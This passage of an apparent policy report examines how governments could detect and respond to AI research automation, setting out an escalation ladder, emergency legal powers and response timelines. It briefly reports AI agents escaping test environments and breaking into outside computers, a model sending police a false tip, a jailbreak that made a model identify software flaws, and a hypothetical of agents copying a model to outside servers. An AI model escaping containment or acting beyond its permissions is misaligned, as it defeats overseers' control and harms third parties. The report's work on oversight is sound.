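| 1. Watch | Losing its AI agents would hurt the developer's research more than losing half its technical staff | Monthly reports | Head of CAISI | 12 months | Developer fails the entry test in two reviews |
| 2. Examine | Pace has plausibly doubled, or a new model passes a set of research tasks | Resident examiners | Head of CAISI | 6 months | Two reviews find neither condition |
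| 3. Contain | Pace has probably doubled, and people examine a falling share of important changes | Stronger security, and outside tests before internal use | Secretary of Commerce | 90 days | Developer restores human review; security rules stay |
| 4. Reallocate | Pace has probably tripled | Compute and staff move to safety and applications | President | 60 days | Safety case for resuming |
| 5. Halt | Substantial evidence of imminent severe harm | Named research workloads stop | President, with court review | 14 days | Safety case for resuming |

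The first entry test comes from Clymer and colleagues, who use it to define the point at which AI automates most of a developer's research. The doubling, the tripling and the research tasks come from Davidson, and the standard of evidence for a halt comes from ARI. IFP and Chan and colleagues propose most of the actions. The expiry dates have no published source, and assigning the orders to these officials assumes they have the legal authority to issue them. Anthropic would already be at level 2 based on METR's estimate and baseline.

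Suppose a fictional developer, Northlake, reaches level 1 in January and starts to file monthly reports. In May its estimated speedup is between 1.4 and 2.3, so a doubling is plausible. Northlake moves to level 2, and CAISI sends in examiners. They find that a new data centre explains part of the rise, and Northlake stays at level 2 over the summer. By September the estimate is 1.9 to 2.7, and the examiners find that people now look at 30% of important changes, down from 70% in the spring. The Secretary of Commerce orders level 3, and outside evaluators must test Northlake's next model before it does any research.

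In November the estimate rises to between 2.7 and 3.8. Northlake has been spending 60 of its 100 units of compute on improving capabilities, 20 on safety research and 20 on customers. The President orders level 4. Northlake cuts capabilities research to 15 units, raises safety research to 35, which satisfies Davidson's ratio, and puts the other 50 into customers and applications.

By January the speedup has fallen to 1.6 because Northlake moved its compute. It could move the compute back within days, so the President renews the order. Northlake returns to level 3 in March, after showing examiners that its staff can check the agents' work at the higher speed.

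The President could order a halt without going through level 4 first. If the examiners had found in September that agents were copying a dangerous model to outside servers, the President could have gone straight to level 5. The order would have stopped only the workloads involved and let the rest of the company carry on.

### Who would run the response

IFP would make the Commerce Department the lead agency on frontier AI, with CAISI as the government's centre of expertise. CAISI would advise the agencies that handle particular dangers, such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on biological risks, the National Security Agency on hacking and the Treasury on financial risks. Intelligence agencies would warn senior leaders when Chinese developers' work posed an imminent risk.

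On 4 October President Trump instead put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. It reports to Trump and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton leads it with Emil Michael of the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management, and none of the four comes from the Commerce Department. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, as Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

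*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027. The President's science advisers will write a report for the task force on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Research automation could fit under the last of these. Michael's reporting system is supposed to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and other issues, but Stan does not mention automation among them.

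So far the task force relies on cooperation. Its members did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting, and they are building on a voluntary accord that AI chief executives signed in September. When the White House presented the accord, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Under this arrangement, an official could use the responses at the first two levels of the illustrative ladder if developers agreed, but a developer could refuse anything stronger.

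Other parts of the government have overlapping jobs. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* notes that the 2026 executive order on AI security gives the National Security Council no role, although a separate memorandum has the National Security Advisor review a joint AI security strategy. The Justice Department also has a Super Intelligence Task Force, which deals with manipulation of the technology by "bad actors" (Bonk, 2026, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*). Several offices could reasonably receive a notice that the pace of research had doubled, and it isn't clear which would have to act.

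The publicly known British plans are more general. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) describes how the UK's Resilience Action Plan adds a National Capabilities Assessment to the country's ranking of risks by likelihood and impact. The assessment tests how well the whole government could respond. This approach suits a danger that nobody can forecast well, because officials can work out what they would need without agreeing on how likely the danger is. But they would still need to decide which warning triggers which response.

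The EU AI Act's categories of serious incident require harm to have happened already, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights, as Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. Their own scheme sorts incidents into those that need international coordination, those that need only an alert and those that need neither. When they tried it on ten cases, the scheme called for coordination in five, only an alert in two and neither in three. Even a case of strategic misalignment by an autonomous agent produced only an alert.

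Gomez and colleagues also found that rules designed for single events miss harms that build up gradually. They suggest responding to an abnormal change in the rate of harm, as banks do with fraud losses. They had psychological harm and manipulation in mind, but the same method would suit research automation.

China may have a more developed structure to build on. Its general emergency law covers preparation, early warning, response and recovery, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) argues that this law could be the basis for handling AI emergencies.

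Governments need more than a written plan, however. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses them partly on whether an emergency plan covers AI and whether agencies have explicit arrangements for working together. It also considers whether governments have held exercises with AI scenarios since 2024, handled real incidents and reviewed them afterwards.

### Should governments fix their responses in advance?

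The main argument for agreeing on responses in advance is speed. If the pace of research could go from double to triple in little more than three months, a government that began designing its response at the first warning level might still be drafting it at the second. An if-then rule also settles who will act and how.

Fixed responses are also more credible. Developers can start to meet level 3's strict security requirements early if they know these are coming, but may gamble on lenient treatment if they expect officials to improvise. Officials are harder to lobby when they follow a published rule than when they have to invent a measure during a crisis.

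The obvious drawback of a simple rule is that it is rigid. It would treat a tripling that came from better training data for mathematics the same as one driven by agents whose work nobody was checking, though the first might call for a much weaker response. An official who must order an expensive measure once a test is met also has a reason to deny that it has been met, as WHO's delay over Ebola suggests. And a threshold that is clear enough for experts to discuss can still be too vague to justify restricting a company. Clymer and colleagues did not want their thresholds to act as triggers, even though the 20 participants in their workshop broadly agreed on them.

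The more serious objection is that a government with the power to order level 4 could misuse it, by steering a company's compute towards projects it preferred or by favouring one developer over another. Leaving the responses undecided doesn't remove this danger, because a president who improvises in an emergency may face fewer limits than one bound by a published ladder. The ladder can protect companies if each level also limits what officials may do, the same tests apply to every developer, and orders lapse unless someone justifies renewing them.

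As with older alert systems, mild measures can be automatic, but disruptive ones need a human decision. A government could still set a deadline for deciding on reallocation or a halt. For example, the President might have seven days to order the measure or publish reasons for refusing. IFP's reluctance to commit makes sense for these measures, but less sense for monthly reports and resident examiners, which provide the evidence for every later decision.

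## Which emergency powers could a government use after a warning?

At the upper levels of the illustrative ladder, the Secretary of Commerce would order a developer to tighten its security, and the President would move its compute or stop its research. No US statute clearly gives either of them that power. Several laws come close to doing so, and in June 2026 the government used one of them to force two Anthropic models off the market within hours. But Congress wrote these laws for other purposes, and they apply more easily to a product that customers use than to a model that a company keeps for its own research.

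After a warning, officials might want to make a company hand over information, restrict its internal use of a model or stop a training run. This is roughly what existing and proposed laws would allow:

| Law | Compel information? | Restrict internal use? | Stop a training run? | Finding needed | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (US) | Yes | Doubtful | Only by diverting compute | A national defence need | While the Act is in force |
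| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (US) | Yes, on foreign-linked dealings | Only with a foreign interest | Only with a foreign interest | An emergency over a threat from abroad | One year, renewable |
| Export controls (US) | Partly | For foreign staff | No | None made public | Until Commerce withdraws the order |
| Communications Act, section 706 (US) | No | No | Only by cutting network links | War or threat of war, for wired networks | Up to six months after the threat ends |
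| FRONTIER Act (US, proposed) | Not under its emergency section | Yes | Yes | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then 90, renewable |
| ARI blueprint (US, proposed) | Through separate filings | Yes | Yes | Present or imminent severe harm | 72 hours, longer if the government goes to court |
| AI Act (EU) | Yes | Disputed | Probably not before release | Action is necessary and appropriate | No fixed limit |
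| Civil Contingencies Act (UK) | Yes | In principle | In principle | An emergency that threatens serious damage | 30 days, or 7 without Parliament's approval |

### What the older American laws allow

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is most useful for gathering information. It lets the President demand records and reports to administer the Act or to study whether American industry can meet defence needs. President Biden used it in an October 2023 order that made developers report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but a president could issue a similar one about research automation and ask for compute records, staff hours and error logs. A company might object that the order regulated AI under the pretext of studying defence supplies.

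The Act also lets the President put defence orders ahead of a company's other work and allocate materials, services and facilities. An order that gave half of a developer's data-centre capacity to military cyber defence would slow the developer's research. Of the existing powers, this one comes closest to the reallocation that IFP proposes, though the compute would go to the military rather than to safety research or customers. The Act is poorly suited to a bare order to stop training, because its purpose is to get the government more of what it needs. Most of the Act also expires unless Congress keeps renewing it.

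The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the President block or regulate transactions after declaring an emergency over an unusual threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The transaction must involve property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. That would cover a Chinese company renting American chips. There is no obvious foreign interest when an American company trains a model on its own chips, although its foreign investors might have one. IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that an AI model and its outputs arguably qualify.

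Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 allows the President, after proclaiming a war or a threat of war, to close facilities for wire communication or take control of them, with compensation for the owners. The President can do the same to radio stations in a lesser emergency. The power over wire facilities might let the President disconnect a data centre from outside networks, but a training run inside the building could continue. The section gives officials no right to see research records.

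### The June order against Anthropic

In practice the government used export controls. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with added safeguards. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had tested the model beforehand and approved its release. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company had no way to sort its customers by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

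The Trump administration and Anthropic gave very different accounts of why the government restricted access to Fable 5. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak that got the model to identify software flaws and write code demonstrating them. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known, that other public models could find them, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

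The order was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce can use to tell one company, confidentially and without public rulemaking, that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and considers the legal basis plausible. The rules can clearly cover a model's weights, but customers never receive the weights. They send a prompt and get an answer, and it isn't clear that this counts as an export.

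The Harvard Law Review essay gives reasons to doubt that it does. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the company "releases" the technology. Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Commerce could argue that foreign developers copy a model's abilities by training on its outputs (distillation). But the rules for ordinary software count against that argument, because they don't treat sharing a program's machine-readable code with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an engineer could, with time, reconstruct the source code from it. Also, one of the regulations Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users in a short list of countries, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country.

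A legal technology company sued on 23 June. On 26 June Commerce exempted "certain trusted partners", according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), and on 30 June it withdrew the controls altogether. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releases and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls but set no criteria and offered no hearing or appeal.

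An order like this would be a poor response to automated AI research. It can take a model away from hundreds of millions of customers while still letting the developer's American staff use it to build its successor. Rozenshtein points out that a control on the weights might lock out some of the researchers best placed to fix the problem that worried the government.

### Releases by request

The government also restricted a release without issuing any order. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). The administration allowed a broad launch in July. That month, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two people, that officials were now deciding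 which companies would get early access to new models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

Trump's own executive order, signed on 2 June, instead sets up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other partners (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the Fable letter imposed exactly the preclearance that the order had disclaimed. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reaches a similar conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI's consent to the request was not entirely free, because it had seen what happened to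 Anthropic two weeks earlier.

The framework would do little about automated research even if every developer took part. It covers only models that pass a classified test of hacking ability, so it would miss a model that was excellent at research but mediocre at hacking. The 30 days also count back from a planned release to outside partners, so they would not apply if a company kept its best research model to itself.

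The administration finished the framework in August and has kept the text secret. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, as calling the approach "opaque, almost vibes-based".

### The supply-chain designation

The government's longest fight with Anthropic began over military contract terms that barred the use of its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused to drop the terms in February. On 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it, even outside military work. This account comes from the US District Court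 for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which describes the government's evidence as "slim".

The Pentagon had made two designations under separate statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief, and the cases went to different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism, Huamani (2026) reported. She also found that the government had violated the First and Fifth Amendments and the procurement statute, but she rejected Anthropic's argument about the separation of powers.

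The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which was much more deferential to the government. In April it refused to pause the second designation. In reasoning quoted by MeriTalk, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer writes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted Anthropic's ability to influence its own models as a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

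Neither statute lets the government stop research, because both govern its purchasing. The case still matters for a warning system because the company involved has published more than most about its research automation. A developer that has seen officials punish a competitor over a contract dispute has reason to be careful about what information it volunteers.

### What the courts would probably allow

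A president might try to halt a training run without relying on any statute. The main precedent against this is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, saying that the army needed the steel. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion set out what has become the standard test. Presidents have the most power when Congress has authorised their action and the least when they defy its wishes. When Congress has been silent, the outcome is uncertain.

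Congress has so far said little about halting AI research. A Just Security essay on the June executive order argues that the courts would quickly block any mandatory permit system that lacked a plausible basis in statute. Halting one training run is a narrower step than requiring permits, but a president would still have to identify the legal authority for it.

Broad wording in an old statute may not be enough to justify a new use of it. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs. No earlier president had used the statute to impose them. Judges could be just as sceptical of a claim that "allocating" facilities under the Defense Production Act includes closing them. Since 2024 they have also stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes.

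The First Amendment protects releases better than internal research. Appeals courts have treated computer code as speech, and the government needs an exceptionally strong reason to stop someone publishing. Licensing schemes for speech generally need clear standards, quick decisions and prompt access to a judge. A company that trains a model for its own use isn't publishing anything, so it would have a weaker claim. It could still win if officials had singled it out for its opinions, as Judge Lin found in Anthropic's case.

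Courts are least willing to question the government's assessment of a danger. At the May hearing in the supply-chain case, two of the three judges on the appeals court in Washington doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). A halt clearly authorized by statute would therefore probably survive a court challenge even if the evidence were weak, so the wording of any new statute is very important.

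### Powers that Congress could create

The clearest authority would come from Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, a bill now before the U.S. House of Representatives. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could apply to particular purposes, so the Secretary could stop a company from using a model for AI research without restricting its customers' use. Unless the order says otherwise, it would also cover any later model trained largely on the original model's outputs. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could mean ten years in prison.

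The Secretary could issue a provisional order before making a full finding. Suppose Commerce serves one on 1 March. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and Commerce then has 30 days to decide, so the decision could come as late as 10 April. The provisional order lapses on 15 April at the latest. Before then, Commerce can replace it with a final order lasting 90 days, which it can renew each time it makes a new finding. The developer can't challenge the evidence in court until there is a final order, so it might have to wait about 40 days to go to court, though it could raise a constitutional claim sooner.

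ARI's blueprint would involve a judge much earlier. Its emergency order takes effect at once but lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. If the government does, the order stays in force while the court considers the case, but lapses if the court hasn't ruled within a fixed period. Only senior officials named in the statute could issue an order. ARI expects such orders to be rare, because each developer's safety framework would have to state the conditions under which the developer must stop.

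ARI's schedule allows three days to assemble evidence about research automation, which is very little time when METR needed eleven weeks to study one company. Three days would be enough if examiners were already inside the company and had been collecting evidence for months, so the schedule depends on the routine oversight in the rest of ARI's plan. The FRONTIER Act gives officials more time but protects the developer less.

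Both proposals require a danger of severe harm, so a doubling in the pace of research would not justify an order under either. Both could support the halt at level 5 of the ladder, but not the reallocation at level 4, which responds to the pace of research. Congress would have to create a separate, milder power for that.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A president who ignored it would be acting against the will of Congress, the weakest position under Jackson's test. But this limit would apply only when the official gives that risk as the reason. An official who described a danger as serious but not catastrophic, or as a matter of foreign access, might still be able to use export controls as Commerce did in June.

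A third proposal, the House "kill switch" bill, followed OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face. It would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky AI models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 23 July 2026). Neither this bill nor the FRONTIER Act has become law, and the Center for American Progress calls both early attempts to address the problem.

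### The European Union, Britain and China

The EU can act without declaring an emergency, because since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer and test a model itself, including by examining its source code. It can tell the developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

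These powers are weaker before a model goes on the market, because the Act exempts research, testing and development at that stage, except for testing in real-world conditions. The exemption's limits became important after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from their test environments. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and some lawyers argued that the exemption put such tests outside the Commission's powers, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

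The Commission could argue that a test stops being laboratory research once an agent breaks into someone else's computer. The companies could reply that "real-world" testing means a planned trial outside the laboratory, not an accident. It would be even harder to apply the Act to automated research that stays inside the company. The Commission's best argument may come from the Act's preamble, which exempts purely internal use of a model only if it isn't essential to a product or service for others. A model that does most of the work of building the company's next product is arguably essential to that product.

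Britain has a much broader power that no government has ever used. Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including requisitioning property and prohibiting specified activities. That could cover a training run, which matters because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Ministers can use the power only if an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security has begun or is about to begin. They must also have an urgent need for new rules because existing law might be too slow or too weak.

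Emergency regulations under the UK's Civil Contingencies Act lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. They must be proportionate and cannot amend the Human Rights Act. The Civil Contingencies Act defines damage to human welfare as concrete harms such as deaths, homelessness or disrupted supplies of food or energy. Faster AI research is not itself such a harm, so ministers would have to show that it was about to cause one.

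China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI have a gap similar to Europe's, because they exempt companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. But the State Council can approve temporary restrictions on network communications during a major security incident. Chinese companies would be unlikely to challenge an order in court, so these legal limits probably matter less than they would in the United States.

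### Abuse and improvisation

The events of June show how improvised powers can favour particular companies. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking capabilities. Commerce then chose which partners could get access again. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), large companies have read the secret framework and open-source developers mostly have not, which gives the large companies another advantage. The Center for American Progress imagines a president holding back one company's model while approving a rival's in which his family has invested. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders could not easily check.

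The administration's defenders can say that it had to act with the laws available. If a jailbreak really did produce a working cyber weapon, waiting for Congress would have been irresponsible. The pressure may also have led Anthropic to train a filter that, by the end of June, blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But Spencer Fane notes that more than 80 cybersecurity executives called the threat overstated, and that weaker models could reproduce the results. The government has never published the evidence that would settle how serious the threat was.

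A statute could make abuse worse by giving a hostile official more power. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would publish final orders but not provisional ones, so a company could be under an order for up to 45 days without the public knowing, although Congress would learn of it within three days. Courts could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, which is a hard standard to meet. Opponents of the bill could reasonably ask why anyone who distrusts this administration would give its Commerce Secretary this power.

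The administration has already stopped a model without such a statute, and the company had no hearing, deadline or published test to rely on. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent and based on technical facts. A good statute would also make officials explain in writing why they restricted one model but not comparable ones, which the FRONTIER Act does not explicitly require.

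Congress could also separate the power to get information from the power to stop research. An official who misuses a demand for records can embarrass a company and leak its trade secrets, but can't shut it down. The first two levels of the ladder need little more than access to records and staff. Without that access, nobody could show a court that a halt was justified.

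## How fast could governments act after a warning?

A government could probably keep up with what follows if it responds when the pace of AI research first doubles, but probably not if it waits for a tenfold speedup. This conclusion comes from comparing rough estimates of how quickly progress would accelerate once AI does all the research with rough estimates of how long a government needs to learn of the change, confirm it, decide what to do and do it. The cases from 2026 suggest that officials can issue an order within days. Confirming the facts takes weeks or months, and building defences can take years.

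### From full automation to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues estimate that progress would reach a tenfold pace about a year and a half after full automation. They average Ho and Whitfill's central figures for three subfields, which gives a λ (how much extra labour helps) of 1.40 and a β (how quickly ideas get harder to find) of 1.01. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of software quality raises the pace of progress by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long.

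They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, because software improvements have recently doubled the efficiency of training about that often. The pace reaches ten times its starting level after about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Solving the same equation for other speeds shows that most of the acceleration comes late:

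| Pace compared with the start | Months after full automation | Days since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 9.5 | 289 |
| 3 times | 12.7 | 96 |
| 5 times | 15.2 | 77 |
| 10 times | 17.1 | 58 |
| 20 times | 18.0 | 29 |

The timetable depends heavily on *r*, the returns to research effort. If β stays at 1.01, the 17 months become about 31 with an *r* of 1.2 and about nine with an *r* of 1.9, the two ends of the range of central estimates.

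AI research is not yet fully automated. The length of task that AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024, and if that continues, AI could handle research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. The doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic came while people still did much of the work, so the company has not reached the table's first row. Governments may therefore have a year or more before the period the table describes, although Chan and colleagues do not rule out full automation sooner.

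### Reasons to expect a slower rise

The 17-month estimate does not account for shortages of compute or data. It also assumes that the effective number of AI researchers grows in step with software quality. That assumption is reasonable when better software lets the company run more models with the same resources. It is more doubtful when better software makes each model more capable, because nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a more capable model is worth.

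Growing compute may also have inflated the estimates of *r*. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large benefits at high levels of training compute but fairly small ones at low levels. Economists have tested these growth models only against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in the table.

Another problem is that the equation leaves out the delay before an improvement takes effect. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines the effect of the time each improvement takes to produce the next one, which he calls the generation time. If the generation time stays fixed, progress can't become infinite by a particular date, however large each improvement is. For that to happen, the generation time must fall rapidly towards zero. Ord expects a period of faster-than-exponential progress to end when developers can't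 shorten the generation time any further.

At ten times the starting pace, software quality in Chan and colleagues' equation doubles about every two weeks. A three-month training run would span about six doublings. Unless developers got most of their gains by repeatedly updating existing models, which Chan and colleagues consider possible, the acceleration would level off earlier.

Ord also identifies a kind of growth that the usual equations miss because they make the rate of improvement depend on a simple power of the AI's capability, *A*. If the rate is proportional to *A* × log *A* instead, progress eventually outpaces any exponential but never reaches a vertical asymptote. His argument gives good reason to doubt the last rows of the table, but a government could still face a doubling or tripling.

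### The steps in a response

A response has five steps. Someone has to detect the change, notify the government, certify that the developer has crossed the milestone, decide what to do and carry out the decision. Real cases and proposed deadlines show how much the time can vary:

| Step | Fast example | Slow example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying agent activity | Anthropic took about two months to notice that a model had sent police a false tip |
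| Notice | OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra's cyber capabilities after about a day | Moran's bill would allow seven days |
| Certification | OpenAI confirmed its own Astra finding in under four weeks | METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks |
| Decision | The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 three days after its release | The White House task force has 120 days to settle its approach to AI |
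| Execution | Anthropic had about 90 minutes to obey the Fable 5 order | US agencies have until 2030 to replace vulnerable encryption |

Suppose a developer detects a speedup at once and files its report on the seventh day. Certifiers then take an assumed 30 days, and an official issues an order three days later. The whole response takes 40 days. If AI research is moving at twice today's pace, the developer makes as much progress in that time as it would in 80 days at today's pace. At ten times today's pace, it makes 400 days' worth.

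Even 400 days' worth of progress is too low an estimate if the acceleration continues. In Chan and colleagues' equation, the pace would rise from ten times the starting level to more than thirty times during those 40 days, and the developer would make nearly 700 days' worth of progress. The equation is close to breaking down by then, so the exact figure is unreliable.

Certification takes 30 of the 40 days. Shortening the reporting deadline from seven days to 72 hours would save four days, while using examiners who already knew the company and needed only ten days to certify would save 20. Lawmakers who want a faster response should therefore focus more on certification than on the reporting deadline.

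The example also assumes immediate detection. If detecting the speedup takes two months and certifying it takes METR's eleven weeks, the total comes to 147 days. A government responding to a doubling of the pace would then act well after the pace had tripled, because the table puts only 96 days between doubling and tripling. A 40-day response would fit into that gap and each later one up to the tenfold level, but not into the 29 days between tenfold and twentyfold.

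Congress works far too slowly to give the government a power it lacks once AI research has started to accelerate. If the FRONTIER Act lapses on 3 January, 164 days will have passed since the House referred it to committee. At twice today's pace, AI research would make as much progress in that time as it now makes in almost eleven months.

### The encryption warning of December 2026

The fullest test of such a response so far concerned encryption. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two improved attacks that its researchers found with a Claude model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack threatened systems in use.

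The companies were privately reporting more serious findings to the government. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that they had been in talks with the administration since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause this work, but it isn't clear whether all of them did. These details come from one journalist, and Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, says The Next Web had not independently verified them.

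On 2 December the NSA publicly urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. In the announcement, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the agency said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said they had "promptly reported" these to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

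At least ten weeks passed between the start of the talks and the public warning if the talks began at the very end of summer, and possibly more than five months if they began in June. The government acted before the public warning by asking for the pause. Nobody has published the date of that request, and Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their exact discovery timelines, so outsiders can't calculate how long either the notice or the first response took.

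Some of the delay before the public warning was probably useful, because an earlier announcement could have told attackers where to look before defenders were ready. According to VandeHei, the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

Britain learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. The day after the NSA's warning, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called the discovery new and valid but said there was no immediate threat (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the affected algorithms. Britain could confirm the warning and advise its own public within a day because the two governments already had a trusted channel.

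Replacing the encryption will take much longer than warning about it. The NSA told operators to list the algorithms they use, modernise their key management systems and decide what to do with equipment they can't update. New national security purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). An earlier executive order had already moved the federal deadline for completion from 2035 to 2030. Britain kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew most about the danger, aim to finish their migration in the first half of 2027.

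Responses to a warning about automated research would also differ in speed. A company can stop a training run within hours, but security and other defences can take years to build.

The public messages were also confusing. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the threat. On Monday 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on two of the new post-quantum standards. On Wednesday the NSA urged everyone to adopt those standards quickly. It also joined two other agencies in saying that the recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The two discoveries were separate, and independent cryptographers said Monday's attack wasn't practical, but the public had no easy way to know this. Cryptocurrency prices plunged and shares in cybersecurity companies soared.

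A doubling in the pace of AI research would be harder to handle. Government specialists can check a weakness in encryption because it is a mathematical finding, and VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models and manage an encryption crisis. Officials also had a remedy ready to recommend. A speedup at one company would come with no proof to check and no replacement standard to install. The episode shows that developers will sometimes report a dangerous capability when no law clearly requires it, but they may be less willing when the capability is central to their business, as research automation is.

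### What war games can add

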